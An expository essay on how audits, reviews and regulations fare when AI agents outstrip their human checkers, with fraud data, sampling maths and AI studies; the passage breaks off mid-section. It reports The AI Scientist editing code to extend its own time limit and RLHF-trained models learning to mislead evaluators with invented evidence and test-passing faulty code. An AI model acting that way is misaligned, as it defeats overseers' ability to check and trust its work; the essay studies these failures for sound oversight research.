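# Organizational controls when workers are more capable than the people who check them

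## How organizations check work, and what they assume about the checker

Organizational controls are the ways an organization prevents, detects or corrects errors and misconduct in its own work. In most of them, a *checker* reviews, audits or approves what a *worker* has done. Either can be a person or an AI system. Until recently both were nearly always people, often with similar training and working at a similar pace. Companies now give some of the work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, a browser or a payment system. The obvious first step is to apply the existing controls to these agents.

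### One payment and six controls

Suppose a factory owes a supplier $40,000 for pumps. A clerk enters the invoice, and a manager compares it with the purchase order and delivery note before approving it. This is *review and approval*. *Segregation of duties* means splitting a sensitive task so that no single party can both commit and conceal a wrong, so the clerk who enters invoices can neither register new suppliers nor release money. *Access limits* enforce that split in the software, where the clerk's login opens the invoice screen but nothing that moves cash. At the end of the month, another employee does the *reconciliation*, matching the factory's ledger against the bank's statement, which is an independent record because the clerk has no control over it. Later in the year, an internal auditor does a *sampling audit*, tracing perhaps 60 of the year's 12,000 payments back to their paperwork.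 The clerk must also take two consecutive weeks of *mandatory leave* each year, during which a colleague does the job and may discover any fraud that needed daily attention to stay hidden.

These controls guard against mistakes as well as theft. Whether the clerk mistypes one digit of the supplier's account number or deliberately enters a cousin's, the manager sees a plausible account number and a correct amount. The manager can catch either by comparing the number with last year's invoice, but not by checking only the amount. Theft is more likely to escape notice, though, because a thief can choose a spot the manager never checks, while an honest mistake can happen anywhere.

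The controls also differ greatly in how much the checker has to know. The manager should know roughly what pumps cost and whether the factory needed any, while the employee who does the reconciliation only has to notice that two numbers differ. Some controls should therefore work with a much less capable checker than others.

A 2024 test of an AI agent gives a small example of why organizations segregate duties. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system for automating research, with a time limit on its experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments run faster. The system had access to the control on its own work, which is what a factory prevents by keeping the clerk away from the list of approved suppliers.

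### Capability parity and its three gaps

*Capability parity* means that the worker and the checker are roughly equal in how well they understand the work, how much of it they can handle and how fast they can act. Parity can fail in any one of these respects without failing in the others.

A *comprehension gap* exists when the checker understands the work less well than the worker does. After an electrician rewires a kitchen, the homeowner can see that the lights come on, but not that the cable behind the plaster is too thin for the oven, and might not recognize the fault even if the wall were open. A *volume gap* exists when the checker understands the work but doesn't have time to check all of it, as when a teacher has 150 essays to mark by morning. A *response-time gap* exists when the worker can do harm faster than the checker can notice and stop it. A parent sitting beside a learner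 driver knows the road better than the learner and has only one driver to watch, but by the time the parent shouts, the car is already in the junction.

Parity concerns the particular piece of work, so a checker who is far less able than the worker overall can still be adequate. An accountant can check an engineer's travel claims without knowing any engineering. The checker also does not need to be able to do the work, since people find mistakes in books they could never have written. It is less clear how far this applies to harder work.

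The gaps also make one another worse. A manager who does not understand an invoice can often work it out in an hour, so more time may close a comprehension gap, but a manager with forty invoices due before lunch does not have that hour. Acting in time also depends on understanding. Passi and Singh divide effective oversight of an agent into knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over its behavior and timely intervention when it fails, and they argue that intervention does little good without the other three. A pause button, for example, does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

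If the factory replaces the clerk with an AI agent, all three gaps can appear at once. The agent may know the tax treatment of imported pumps better than the manager who signs. It can prepare many times as many invoices as the clerk, and if its login can release money, it could send a batch of wrong payments before anyone has looked at the first. If yearly payments rise from 12,000 to 120,000 and the auditor still checks 60, the audited share falls from one in 200 to one in 2,000. A random sample of 60 still estimates the error rate about as well as before, but at the same error rate, roughly ten times as many bad payments go out unexamined.

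Whether volume or difficulty overwhelms the checkers first probably depends on the trade. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect that at AI companies using AI to do their own research, volume will overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts could not understand. The AI company Anthropic classes its model Claude as "leading" a piece of work when Claude completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. By that measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the human to understand what Claude has produced. A company can therefore keep its review and approval steps after its reviewers have stopped understanding the work.

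This raises two questions. The first is how each kind of control degrades when the checker is less capable than the worker. The second is whether the *skeptics' reassurance*, the argument that controls which contain fallible and dishonest employees will also contain AI agents, still holds if those controls turn out to need a checker roughly as capable as the worker.

### What the rules ask of the checker

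The rules that govern checkers only partly require parity, though one would expect them to require it if it were a recognized condition of good control. Nearly all of these rules require competence, but a rule can set the standard absolutely (the checker must hold a certain qualification), relative to the task (the checker must know enough for this job), or relative to the worker (the checker must understand the work about as well as the person who did it). Only the last standard would amount to parity in comprehension.

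Auditing standards base the competence an auditor needs on the assigned work, not on how much the finance director knows. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, requires auditors to have the knowledge, skill and ability that their assigned work calls for. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, requires much the same of internal auditors in its 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards. Its previous standards explicitly accepted a gap in expertise: internal auditors needed enough knowledge to evaluate the risk of fraud, but were not expected to have the expertise of someone whose main job is investigating it. When the subject lies outside accounting, auditors can bring in a specialist, such as an actuary to check an insurer's reserves, but they still have to evaluate the specialist's qualifications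 and work.

A standard that requires checkers to be competent for the task can substitute for one that compares them with the worker, as long as both belong to the same profession. If one trained accountant prepares the books and another audits them, an auditor who is competent enough for the job is usually close to the preparer in ability. That may be why standard-setters never had to spell out the comparison. The substitution fails once workers become more capable and the standard for checkers stays the same.

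US bank supervisors came closer to writing the comparison down. Banks rely on *models*, quantitative methods that turn data into estimates such as the chance that a borrower will default, and a faulty model can lose a bank a lot of money before anyone notices. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". The agencies defined this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed, and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

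A check can fail on any of these three points. On incentives, the agencies wanted the challengers to be separate from the model's developers, and they warned that a model's users seldom question results that benefit them. Competence meant technical knowledge and modeling skill. Influence meant enough authority and standing that somebody acts on the findings.

The competence condition is based on the model and does not ask validators to match the developer's ability. Staff who validate a model, or test whether it performs as intended, should have the necessary knowledge and expertise, and the agencies noted that the complexity of many models may call for a high level of it. If abler developers build more complex models, the bank therefore needs abler validators, which brings the condition closer to parity than a fixed qualification would.

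In *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve's covering letter to the guidance, supervisors said that strong governance includes documenting each of a bank's models in enough detail for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it operates. In the guidance itself, they cautioned that a developer is an important source of information about a model but never a sufficient one. So the worker has to explain the work, and the checker may not simply take the worker's word. This works as long as the checker can follow the documents. The supervisors said less about volume and speed. They asked for ongoing monitoring and a review of each model at least once a year, more often if warranted. An annual minimum makes sense for a credit model that changes slowly, but it would be a weak check on a worker that finishes a year's invoices in a morning.

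In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) now describes the people who provide effective challenge as "objective experts" with the appropriate expertise, independence and standing. This standard is, if anything, higher, though expertise is still judged against the task. The agencies also acknowledged that for some models a bank may find it more practical to benchmark against other models, or to use interpretability measures, than to evaluate the theory behind the model. This implicitly concedes that a validator will not always be able to follow the reasoning behind a model and may have to judge it by its behavior.

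The revision is the fullest official account of what makes a checker effective, but it currently excludes AI agents, the workers most likely to become more capable than their checkers. In a footnote, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine suitable controls through its general risk management and governance practices. The OCC (2026) published the same exclusion in its own bulletin. The reason the agencies give is novelty, which does not imply that effective challenge cannot work on agents. According to KPMG (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe or unsound practices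 that stem from poor management of model risk.

The European Union regulates AI systems directly through its AI Act, which places duties on the providers and deployers of *high-risk* systems. This category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, so an agent that only pays a factory's suppliers would probably fall outside it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. *Article 26*, also from the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to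 give them the necessary support.

The EU's wording overlaps a good deal with the American conditions, with authority in place of influence. The standard is again competence for the task, here overseeing, rather than competence relative to the system's capability. Lawmakers did scale the oversight measures as a whole to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a more autonomous agent calls for stronger measures, but this does not specify how much the overseer has to understand. Bodkin and colleagues make the same complaint about Article 14. An overseer could know a system's general strengths and weaknesses well and still be unable to tell whether a particular output is right. The stop button likewise is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. Neither article limits how many decisions one overseer may have to watch, although a generous reading of "necessary support"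 might include enough colleagues.

The legislators set a stricter rule for one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The two-person check resembles the factory's second signature. A second checker helps when the first might be careless or corrupt, but helps much less when both lack the same knowledge.

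None of these rules requires the checker to prove that they understand the work. Other industries do test people's knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues cite the certification rules for nuclear operators and pharmaceutical manufacturers, but note that those people work with engineered systems whose principles are well understood. For the most advanced AI, Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime that requires people to demonstrate understanding before development can continue.

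The European duties have not taken effect either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until then, no regulator will have to decide a case under these articles about how much competence is "necessary" to oversee a system more capable than its overseer.

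## How skilled human fraudsters are compared with their auditors

The skeptics are reassured by experience, because organizations have always employed some dishonest people and their controls have mostly kept the damage within bounds. That experience applies to more capable AI agents only if some of those dishonest people understood the work better than their checkers did. If human fraudsters are usually no more skilled than their checkers, organizations have mostly tried their controls on people about as skilled as the checkers, and nobody should be confident about how the same controls would perform when the skill gap is larger.

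### How frauds come to light

The largest collection of fraud cases probably comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators that published its first survey of members' cases in 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organization they worked for. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it.

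| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| By accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 |
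| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |

Tips exposed more frauds than internal audit, management review and external audit put together. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

A colleague usually has to understand the work to give a useful tip about it. In the factory that buys pumps, the warehouse foreman knows that no pumps arrived that week, and the buyer at the next desk knows that nobody pays $40,000 for that model. Neither is officially a checker, but both can judge this invoice nearly as well as the clerk can. This is partly inference, because ACFE did not ask tipsters how they knew what they reported. Some tips clearly require less understanding, since a supplier who complains about an unpaid bill only has to know its own books.

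Colleagues also notice things about the person. According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral red flag, such as living beyond their means. Colleagues can notice such signs without understanding the accounts. *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), the press release for the survey, adds that fraudsters with these signs cause higher median losses than those without. Investigators recorded the signs after they knew who was guilty, so the 84% probably overstates how visible the signs were at the time. Still, people gain both kinds of knowledge by working alongside someone, and a company that hands a whole department's work to AI agents would lose much of both.

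ACFE also claims that employees are more than twice as likely to give a tip when their organization trains them to recognize fraud, because 71% of employees who gave tips had such training and 29% did not. But about 67% of all organizations in the survey trained their employees, so trained workplaces would have produced most of the tips even if the training did nothing. Adjusting for that lowers the ratio to about 1.2, which is only slight evidence that the training produces more tips.

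Outside auditors examined the financial statements of 83% of these organizations but were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds. This low share probably has more to do with what they were looking for than with their skill. They look for errors big enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, and a theft of $104,000 is often too small. The frauds they did find had a median loss of more than $300,000.

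A better measure of the checkers' competence comes from a question about the main control weakness behind each fraud. Investigators blamed a lack of controls in 33% of cases, someone overriding the controls in 19%, a lack of management review in 18%, and a lack of competent people in oversight roles in only 7%. So they usually saw the main problem as a check that was missing or bypassed. The 7% figure may be too low, because 22% of the respondents were internal auditors, who may have been reluctant to blame people like themselves. An investigator also has to understand the work fairly well to realize that the reviewer did not.

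The methods of concealment were mostly simple too. Fraudsters created fake physical documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%, while only 7% of cases involved forcing or altering a reconciliation. In 11% of cases, the fraudster did not try to conceal the fraud. A fake invoice can take skill to make, but it doesn't have to if nobody will compare it with the delivery note.

### Rank, education and experience

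The median loss in ACFE's survey rose with the fraudster's seniority, from $50,000 for staff-level employees to $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Staff-level employees and managers each committed 41% of the frauds, and owners and executives committed 16%.

This difference arises because owners and executives took a little over three times as much per month as employees ($20,700 against $6,300), and because their frauds lasted nearly three times as long (23 months against 8, with managers at 14). The monthly amount mostly reflects how much money a person can reach. The longer duration is more relevant here, because it means that checkers took longer to catch executives than to catch employees.

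That could be because executives are more skilled, but it could also be because they are more powerful. A bookkeeper who suspects the chief executive risks losing their job by reporting it. ACFE's figures on punishment suggest that power matters a lot. Organizations did not punish 12% of the owners and executives whom investigators had identified as perpetrators, compared with 2% of employees. Investigators named a poor "tone at the top" as the main weakness in 20% of frauds by owners and executives. In the bank supervisors' terms, the checkers may have had the competence to challenge an executive but lacked the influence.

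Education and length of service are closer measures of skill. Fraudsters with no more than a high school education caused a median loss of $55,000, compared with $145,000 for those with a university degree and $234,000 for those with a postgraduate degree. The median loss was $50,000 for people in their first year at the organization and $200,000 for those with more than ten years there. Someone who has been around for ten years knows which reports the manager reads. But educated and long-serving people also tend to hold senior jobs, and ACFE compares simple medians without separating these effects.

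Collusion produces large losses without requiring much skill. Frauds with three or more perpetrators had a median loss of $324,000, against $55,000 for people acting alone, although both typically lasted 12 months. Segregation of duties relies on two people not cooperating, so two people who do cooperate can get around it without either being cleverer than the auditor.

### Executives who used to be auditors

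Accountants traditionally explain fraud with the *fraud triangle* of pressure (such as debt), opportunity and rationalization. Wolfe and Hermanson (2004) added capability as a fourth element in *The Fraud Diamond*. They argued that many frauds, especially the largest, would not have happened without a particular person with the right abilities in the right place. An opportunity is of no use to someone who can't recognize it or can't keep exploiting it for years.

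Wolfe and Hermanson used "capability" to cover a suitable position in the organization, the intelligence to understand and exploit weak controls, confidence, the ability to pressure others into helping, the ability to lie consistently and a tolerance for stress. A fraudster could therefore be highly capable in this sense while knowing less accounting than the auditor. They wrote for practitioners and did not test their argument statistically. More than ten years later, professional audit standards still focused almost exclusively on the triangle, according to *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* (2015). An auditor who relied on the triangle would consider whether a finance director had a motive and an opportunity, but might not ask whether the director was capable enough to get away with fraud.

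The most direct evidence on skill concerns executives who used to be auditors. Albrecht, Mauldin and Newton (2018), in *Do Auditors Recognize the Potential Dark Side of Executives' Accounting Competence?*, considered whether executives' extensive accounting knowledge could make misstatements more likely. Their data covered 3,252 public companies over ten years. In an average year, about 12% of the companies had at least one top executive who had been a partner or manager at a public accounting firm. Of these executives, 61% were chief financial officers and 9% were chief executives.

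Albrecht and colleagues counted a financial report as misstated if the company later corrected it in a restatement, which happened to about 10% of reports. They estimated executives' expected pay from factors such as the company's size, complexity and performance, then subtracted this from actual pay to get excess compensation. They reasoned that unusually generous pay might give executives a reason to make the company's results look better than they were.

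CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting Expertise in C-Suite Increases Likelihood of Misstatements* (2018) reports that having a former auditor at the top of a company did not significantly increase misstatements on its own, but did when combined with high pay. Among companies with no former auditors at the top, those at the 75th percentile of excess pay were only about 4% more likely to misstate than those at the 25th percentile. Among companies with one, the difference was about 30%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 reports were misstated at the lower level of pay, a 30% increase would make it 13 in 100, and most of the well-paid former auditors would still not be misstating anything.

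Albrecht and colleagues suggest two ways a background in auditing could help. A former auditor knows auditors' procedures and can put a misstatement where they are unlikely to find it. A former auditor also knows how auditors negotiate, and may be able to talk them out of demanding a correction this year even after they have found and understood the problem.

The auditors did not seem to allow for any of this. They normally charge a company more when its executives have excess pay, but this premium was much smaller when one of the executives had an audit background. Albrecht and colleagues interpret the discount as a sign that auditors over-trusted people who resembled them. Mauldin said in *Study*, a news item about the research in The Trusted Professional, that competence "lulls auditors into a sense of security." A more innocent explanation is that competent executives keep tidier books,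 which take less time to audit, and Mauldin said that competence generally results in fewer misstatements. But this explanation is weaker where there were other warning signs, and the discount remained even at companies that had tended to push their earnings upward in the past. Albrecht and her co-authors found that an aggressive attitude to reporting strengthened the effect on misstatements but made no difference to the effect on fees.

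These results are limited because restatements include honest errors as well as deliberate ones, and because companies that both overpay their executives and hire former auditors may differ from others in unmeasured ways. The data also capture only misstatements that were eventually discovered. If former auditors are better at hiding misstatements permanently, the ones they hide appear in the data as accurate reports, and the true effect is larger than the measured one.

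These executives had roughly the same training as their auditors. Their advantage was knowing how the audit worked, rather than understanding the accounts better. An auditor may therefore need more than an equal understanding of the accounts when the worker also understands the audit.

The people who supervise the auditors face a similar problem. At a listed company, this is the job of the audit committee, a group of board directors who oversee financial reporting and deal with the outside auditor. In *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management* (2014), Badolato, Donelson and Ege compared committees by their financial expertise and by their members' status relative to the company's managers. It was the combination of expertise and high relative status that went with fewer accounting irregularities and smaller abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments that the company's business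 does not seem to explain. This fits the ACFE figures on rank, since a committee member who understands the accounts but defers to the chief executive is not much of an obstacle to fraud. It also makes those figures harder to interpret, because a company with an expert and respected committee may be better run in other ways.

### What tax examiners miss

Most studies of company fraud start from discovered frauds. Tax authorities have better data because they examine some returns at random, including ones that nobody suspects. Random selection avoids bias in which returns get examined, but examiners can still miss evasion in those returns. The *detection rate* is the probability that a checker who examines a faulty item recognizes the fault.

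In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), Feinstein used differences between examiners at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to estimate how much evasion they missed. Suppose two examiners each receive 100 similar returns, and one finds evasion in 24 while the other finds it in 12. The second examiner has missed about half of what the first would have found. Feinstein's statistical model made this comparison across many examiners at once while allowing for differences between taxpayers, and he found that detection rates varied substantially between examiners.

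These examiners all worked for the same agency and were assigned to find the same thing, so a rule that checkers must be qualified still leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much they will find. Comparing examiners shows how far the weaker ones fall short of the stronger ones, but it can't reveal kinds of evasion that all of them miss. Any estimate of total evasion therefore depends on the model's assumptions.

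In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), Guyton and co-authors combined data from the IRS's random audits with data from its ordinary audits and from targeted enforcement, such as its campaigns against hidden foreign accounts. They found that random audits missed most of the evasion that went through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, which are firms whose profits are taxable on their owners' personal returns. A bigger random sample would not have helped, because examiners could miss the evasion even when they audited the right return.

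After correcting for evasion that audits miss, Guyton and co-authors estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%. About 6 percentage points of that top figure, or less than a third of it, are sophisticated evasion that the audits did not detect, though this is still a lot of money. These estimates depend on a model because nobody can directly observe undetected evasion.

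They explain the pattern by the fixed cost of hiding money well. That cost is worth paying for someone with a large income and a relatively high chance of an audit, but not for a plumber who leaves out a few cash jobs. The rich taxpayer doesn't need to know more tax law than the examiner, because advisers can supply the expertise. The plumber usually has to rely on his own knowledge, as do most of the clerks in ACFE's survey.

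### The Madoff examinations

Bernard Madoff is the obvious example of a fraudster who was too clever for his auditors. He told clients he was investing their money in shares and options, but he paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits until the scheme collapsed in December 2008. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, had looked into him several times. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by the SEC's Inspector General, explains how it missed the fraud.

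The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had conducted three examinations and two investigations. The Inspector General found that the SEC had often assigned inexperienced staff and planned the work poorly. Some examiners concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers, a subject they knew, when they should have asked whether he was trading for his clients at all. They caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations. Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, and he probably knew far more about trading than the SEC staff who questioned him.

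The examiners didn't need to understand Madoff's strategy to expose the fraud. Shares that a broker holds for its clients leave a record at the Depository Trust Company, the central depository for US securities. Anyone who compared that record with Madoff's client statements would have seen that the shares weren't there. In the first examination, staff wanted the depository's records but got them from Madoff. Later examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data and never sent it. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository, and nobody followed it up properly. He told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call and the whole thing to be over within days.

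Madoff is therefore weaker evidence for the power of superior skill than he first appears. He was good at managing examiners, which is part of what Wolfe and Hermanson meant by capability, but the fraud itself was crude, and an independent record would have revealed it to someone who knew nothing about options. Some outsiders also understood the subject well enough to detect it. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos, whose skill matched Madoff's, worked out from the reported returns that the strategy could not be real and repeatedly told the SEC. His complaints failed because they reached people who couldn't judge them and didn't make the one inquiry that would have settled the matter.

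### How far the premise holds

In everyday workplace fraud, the fraudster usually seems to be only slightly more skilled than the checker, if at all, and often less skilled. Most of the fraudsters in ACFE's survey were clerks and managers who used fake documents, often where nobody was checking, and colleagues or ordinary reviews exposed most of them.

That conclusion is much less certain for the costliest frauds. Financial statement fraud, the deliberate misstatement of a company's accounts, made up only 6% of ACFE's cases but had a median size of $1 million and lasted a median of 24 months. (ACFE measures these frauds by the size of the misstatement because the actual losses are spread over many parties.) Across all its cases, the average loss was $1,457,000, about 14 times the median, so a small number of large frauds accounts for most of the money. The effects of skill, rank and collusion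 are also hardest to separate in these large frauds. The best evidence that skill has an effect of its own comes from the former auditors, and even among them, skill had little effect without a financial motive.

All of this describes frauds that somebody found. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had dealt with since January 2024, and accepted it only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. Asking for the largest case tilts the survey toward big frauds, but undetected frauds are left out whatever their size. If skilled fraudsters are harder to catch, they will be underrepresented, and the effect could be large. Suppose half of all fraudsters are more skilled than their checkers, and organizations eventually catch 10% of them and 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 fraudsters, investigators would see 50 who were more skilled than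 their checkers and 300 who weren't. They would conclude that one fraudster in seven was more skilled than the checkers, when the true share was half.

Those numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The same bias affects the median fraud duration of 12 months, since a fraud that is still running has no end date and is left out. ACFE reports an estimate that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud, but this is its members' opinion and cannot replace the missing data. The tax research is one of the few cases where researchers could check audits against a second source of information, and it found skilled evasion that the audits had missed. Companies rarely have such a source for their own staff. Their record is therefore decent evidence that ordinary controls contain people of roughly the checkers' ability, but poor evidence about more capable workers, because it is least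 likely to include the cases where the controls failed completely.

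## What happens to detection when the checker understands less than the worker

Even without a good record of frauds by more capable workers, we can calculate how much less effective a sampling audit becomes as the checker's detection rate falls. Experiments give some idea of how low that rate gets when people judge work they can't fully follow.

### The sampling calculation

Suppose a share p of the factory's invoices are faulty and an auditor picks one at random. The chance that it is faulty is p, and if it is, the auditor recognizes the fault with probability d, the detection rate. So the chance that this invoice reveals a fault is p·d, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − p·d. If the auditor examines n invoices and treats each as a separate draw, the chance that none of them reveals anything is (1 − p·d)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is the remainder:

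P = 1 − (1 − p·d)^n

If 2% of invoices are faulty, a sample of 150 contains three faulty ones on average.

| Detection rate d | Chance that 150 invoices reveal a fault | Invoices needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 26% | about 1,500 |
| 0 | 0% | no sample is large enough |

The necessary sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the share of faults the checker recognizes. An auditor who recognizes one fault in ten therefore has to examine about ten times as many invoices as one who recognizes every fault. The formula doesn't include how d depends on the difference in ability between worker and checker. Some researchers model that difference with the Elo ratings used in chess. Checking is often easier than doing, so d probably doesn't fall much when the worker is only somewhat more capable than the checker.

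A low detection rate also makes a clean sample weaker evidence. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 150 invoices and assumes d = 1 can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of all invoices are faulty. If d is really 0.1, the same sample is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 20%, and the auditor can't tell from the sample which value of d is correct.

*AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit sampling, separates sampling risk, which comes from examining only some of the items, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else that can go wrong. It notes that examining every item doesn't help an auditor who fails to recognize misstatements, which is the case in the last row of the table. But the wording that applies until 15 December 2026 adds that good planning, supervision and quality control can make nonsampling risk negligible. That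 is reasonable when a junior auditor is careless, because a supervisor can catch what the junior overlooked, but much less so when the supervisor doesn't understand the item either.

Under the standard, auditors should also project what they find onto the items they did not examine. In its example, an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatements and projects $60,000 for the whole account. If the auditor had recognized only half of the overstatement in those 50 items, the right projection would have been $120,000. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but leave it at half the true figure.

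### Faults the checker misses every time

The formula assumes that misses are independent, so an auditor who overlooks a fault on one invoice is as likely as before to catch it on the next. This is about right when the auditor is tired or hurried, but an auditor who doesn't understand the fault will miss it on every invoice in the sample.

Suppose an AI agent applies the wrong tax rule to imported pumps, which affects 2% of invoices. At one audit firm, every auditor knows the correct rule but is so rushed that they notice only one error in ten. At another, one auditor in ten knows the rule and catches every error, while the other nine don't know it and catch none. The average detection rate is 0.1 at both firms. At the first firm, a sample of 150 invoices has a 26% chance of exposing the problem, and a sample of 1,500 has a 95% chance. At the second, the chance is a little under 10% with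 a sample of 150 and can't exceed 10% with a sample of any size, because nine times in ten the auditor assigned to check it doesn't know the rule.

More generally, when d varies from one auditor to another, the true chance of finding a repeated fault is the average of 1 − (1 − p·d)^n over the possible values of d. Each increase in d adds less to this chance than the one before, so the average is never higher than what the formula gives for the average d, and it can be far lower. As the sample grows, the true chance approaches the probability that the auditor can recognize the fault at all.

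The formula works better when there are many kinds of fault, because the auditor will probably recognize at least one. But the auditor will then find only the familiar kinds, and correcting those leaves the others in place. AI agents may make this problem worse, because fifty copies of one agent run on the same model and are more likely than fifty clerks to repeat a single mistake.

The wrong procedure can also reduce d to zero, however able the auditor is. The PCAOB gives the example of asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's ledger, which can't be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones.

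### Honest and concealed faults

When a fault is honest, d depends on how visible it is and how much the checker knows. A worker who conceals a fault lowers d on purpose, perhaps by forging a delivery note or, like the former auditors who became executives, by knowing where auditors seldom look. A comprehension gap lowers d more when faults are concealed, because a worker who understands the work better than the checker can also better judge which faults the checker will miss.

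A detection rate measured on honest faults therefore overstates how often reviewers catch concealed ones. A company could estimate d by planting known errors among its invoices and counting how many the reviewers catch, but this only measures how well they find errors hidden as well as the tester could hide them. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking fraud, and tells them to consider how managers could conceal fraud.

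Honest faults can also become harder to find. A more capable worker makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be subtle. Suppose an agent's fault rate, p, falls from 2% to 1% while the reviewers' detection rate, d, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Even if the reviewers check every item, the share that goes out with an unnoticed fault, p·(1 − d), falls only from 1% to 0.9%. The drop in detection cancels most of the benefit of halving the fault rate.

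### When training rewards approval

Training can also lower d without anyone intending it. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People can only reward what looks right to them, so the model may learn to make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing short programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge a model's work before and after the model was trained. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the programmers ten minutes for each program. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model on ratings of similar answers and another on general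 user preferences.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. The last column is roughly 1 − d, where d is the detection rate, so detection of faulty programs fell from about 70% to 52%, and detection of wrong answers fell from 59% to 35% in one case and from 53% to 30% in the other. The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance for a yes-or-no judgment.

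The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on running a few simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the way people check programs. Its faulty programs often passed the evaluators' tests too. On the questions, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and at keeping a wrong argument consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding apparent quality rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

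This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even for 2024, and some of the errors were due to the short time limits. The evaluators for each task also had similar skills, so the experiment can't show how quickly d falls as the comprehension gap widens.

### Judging answers without being able to verify them

In more recent experiments, people have judged answers from finished AI systems without being able to verify them easily. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

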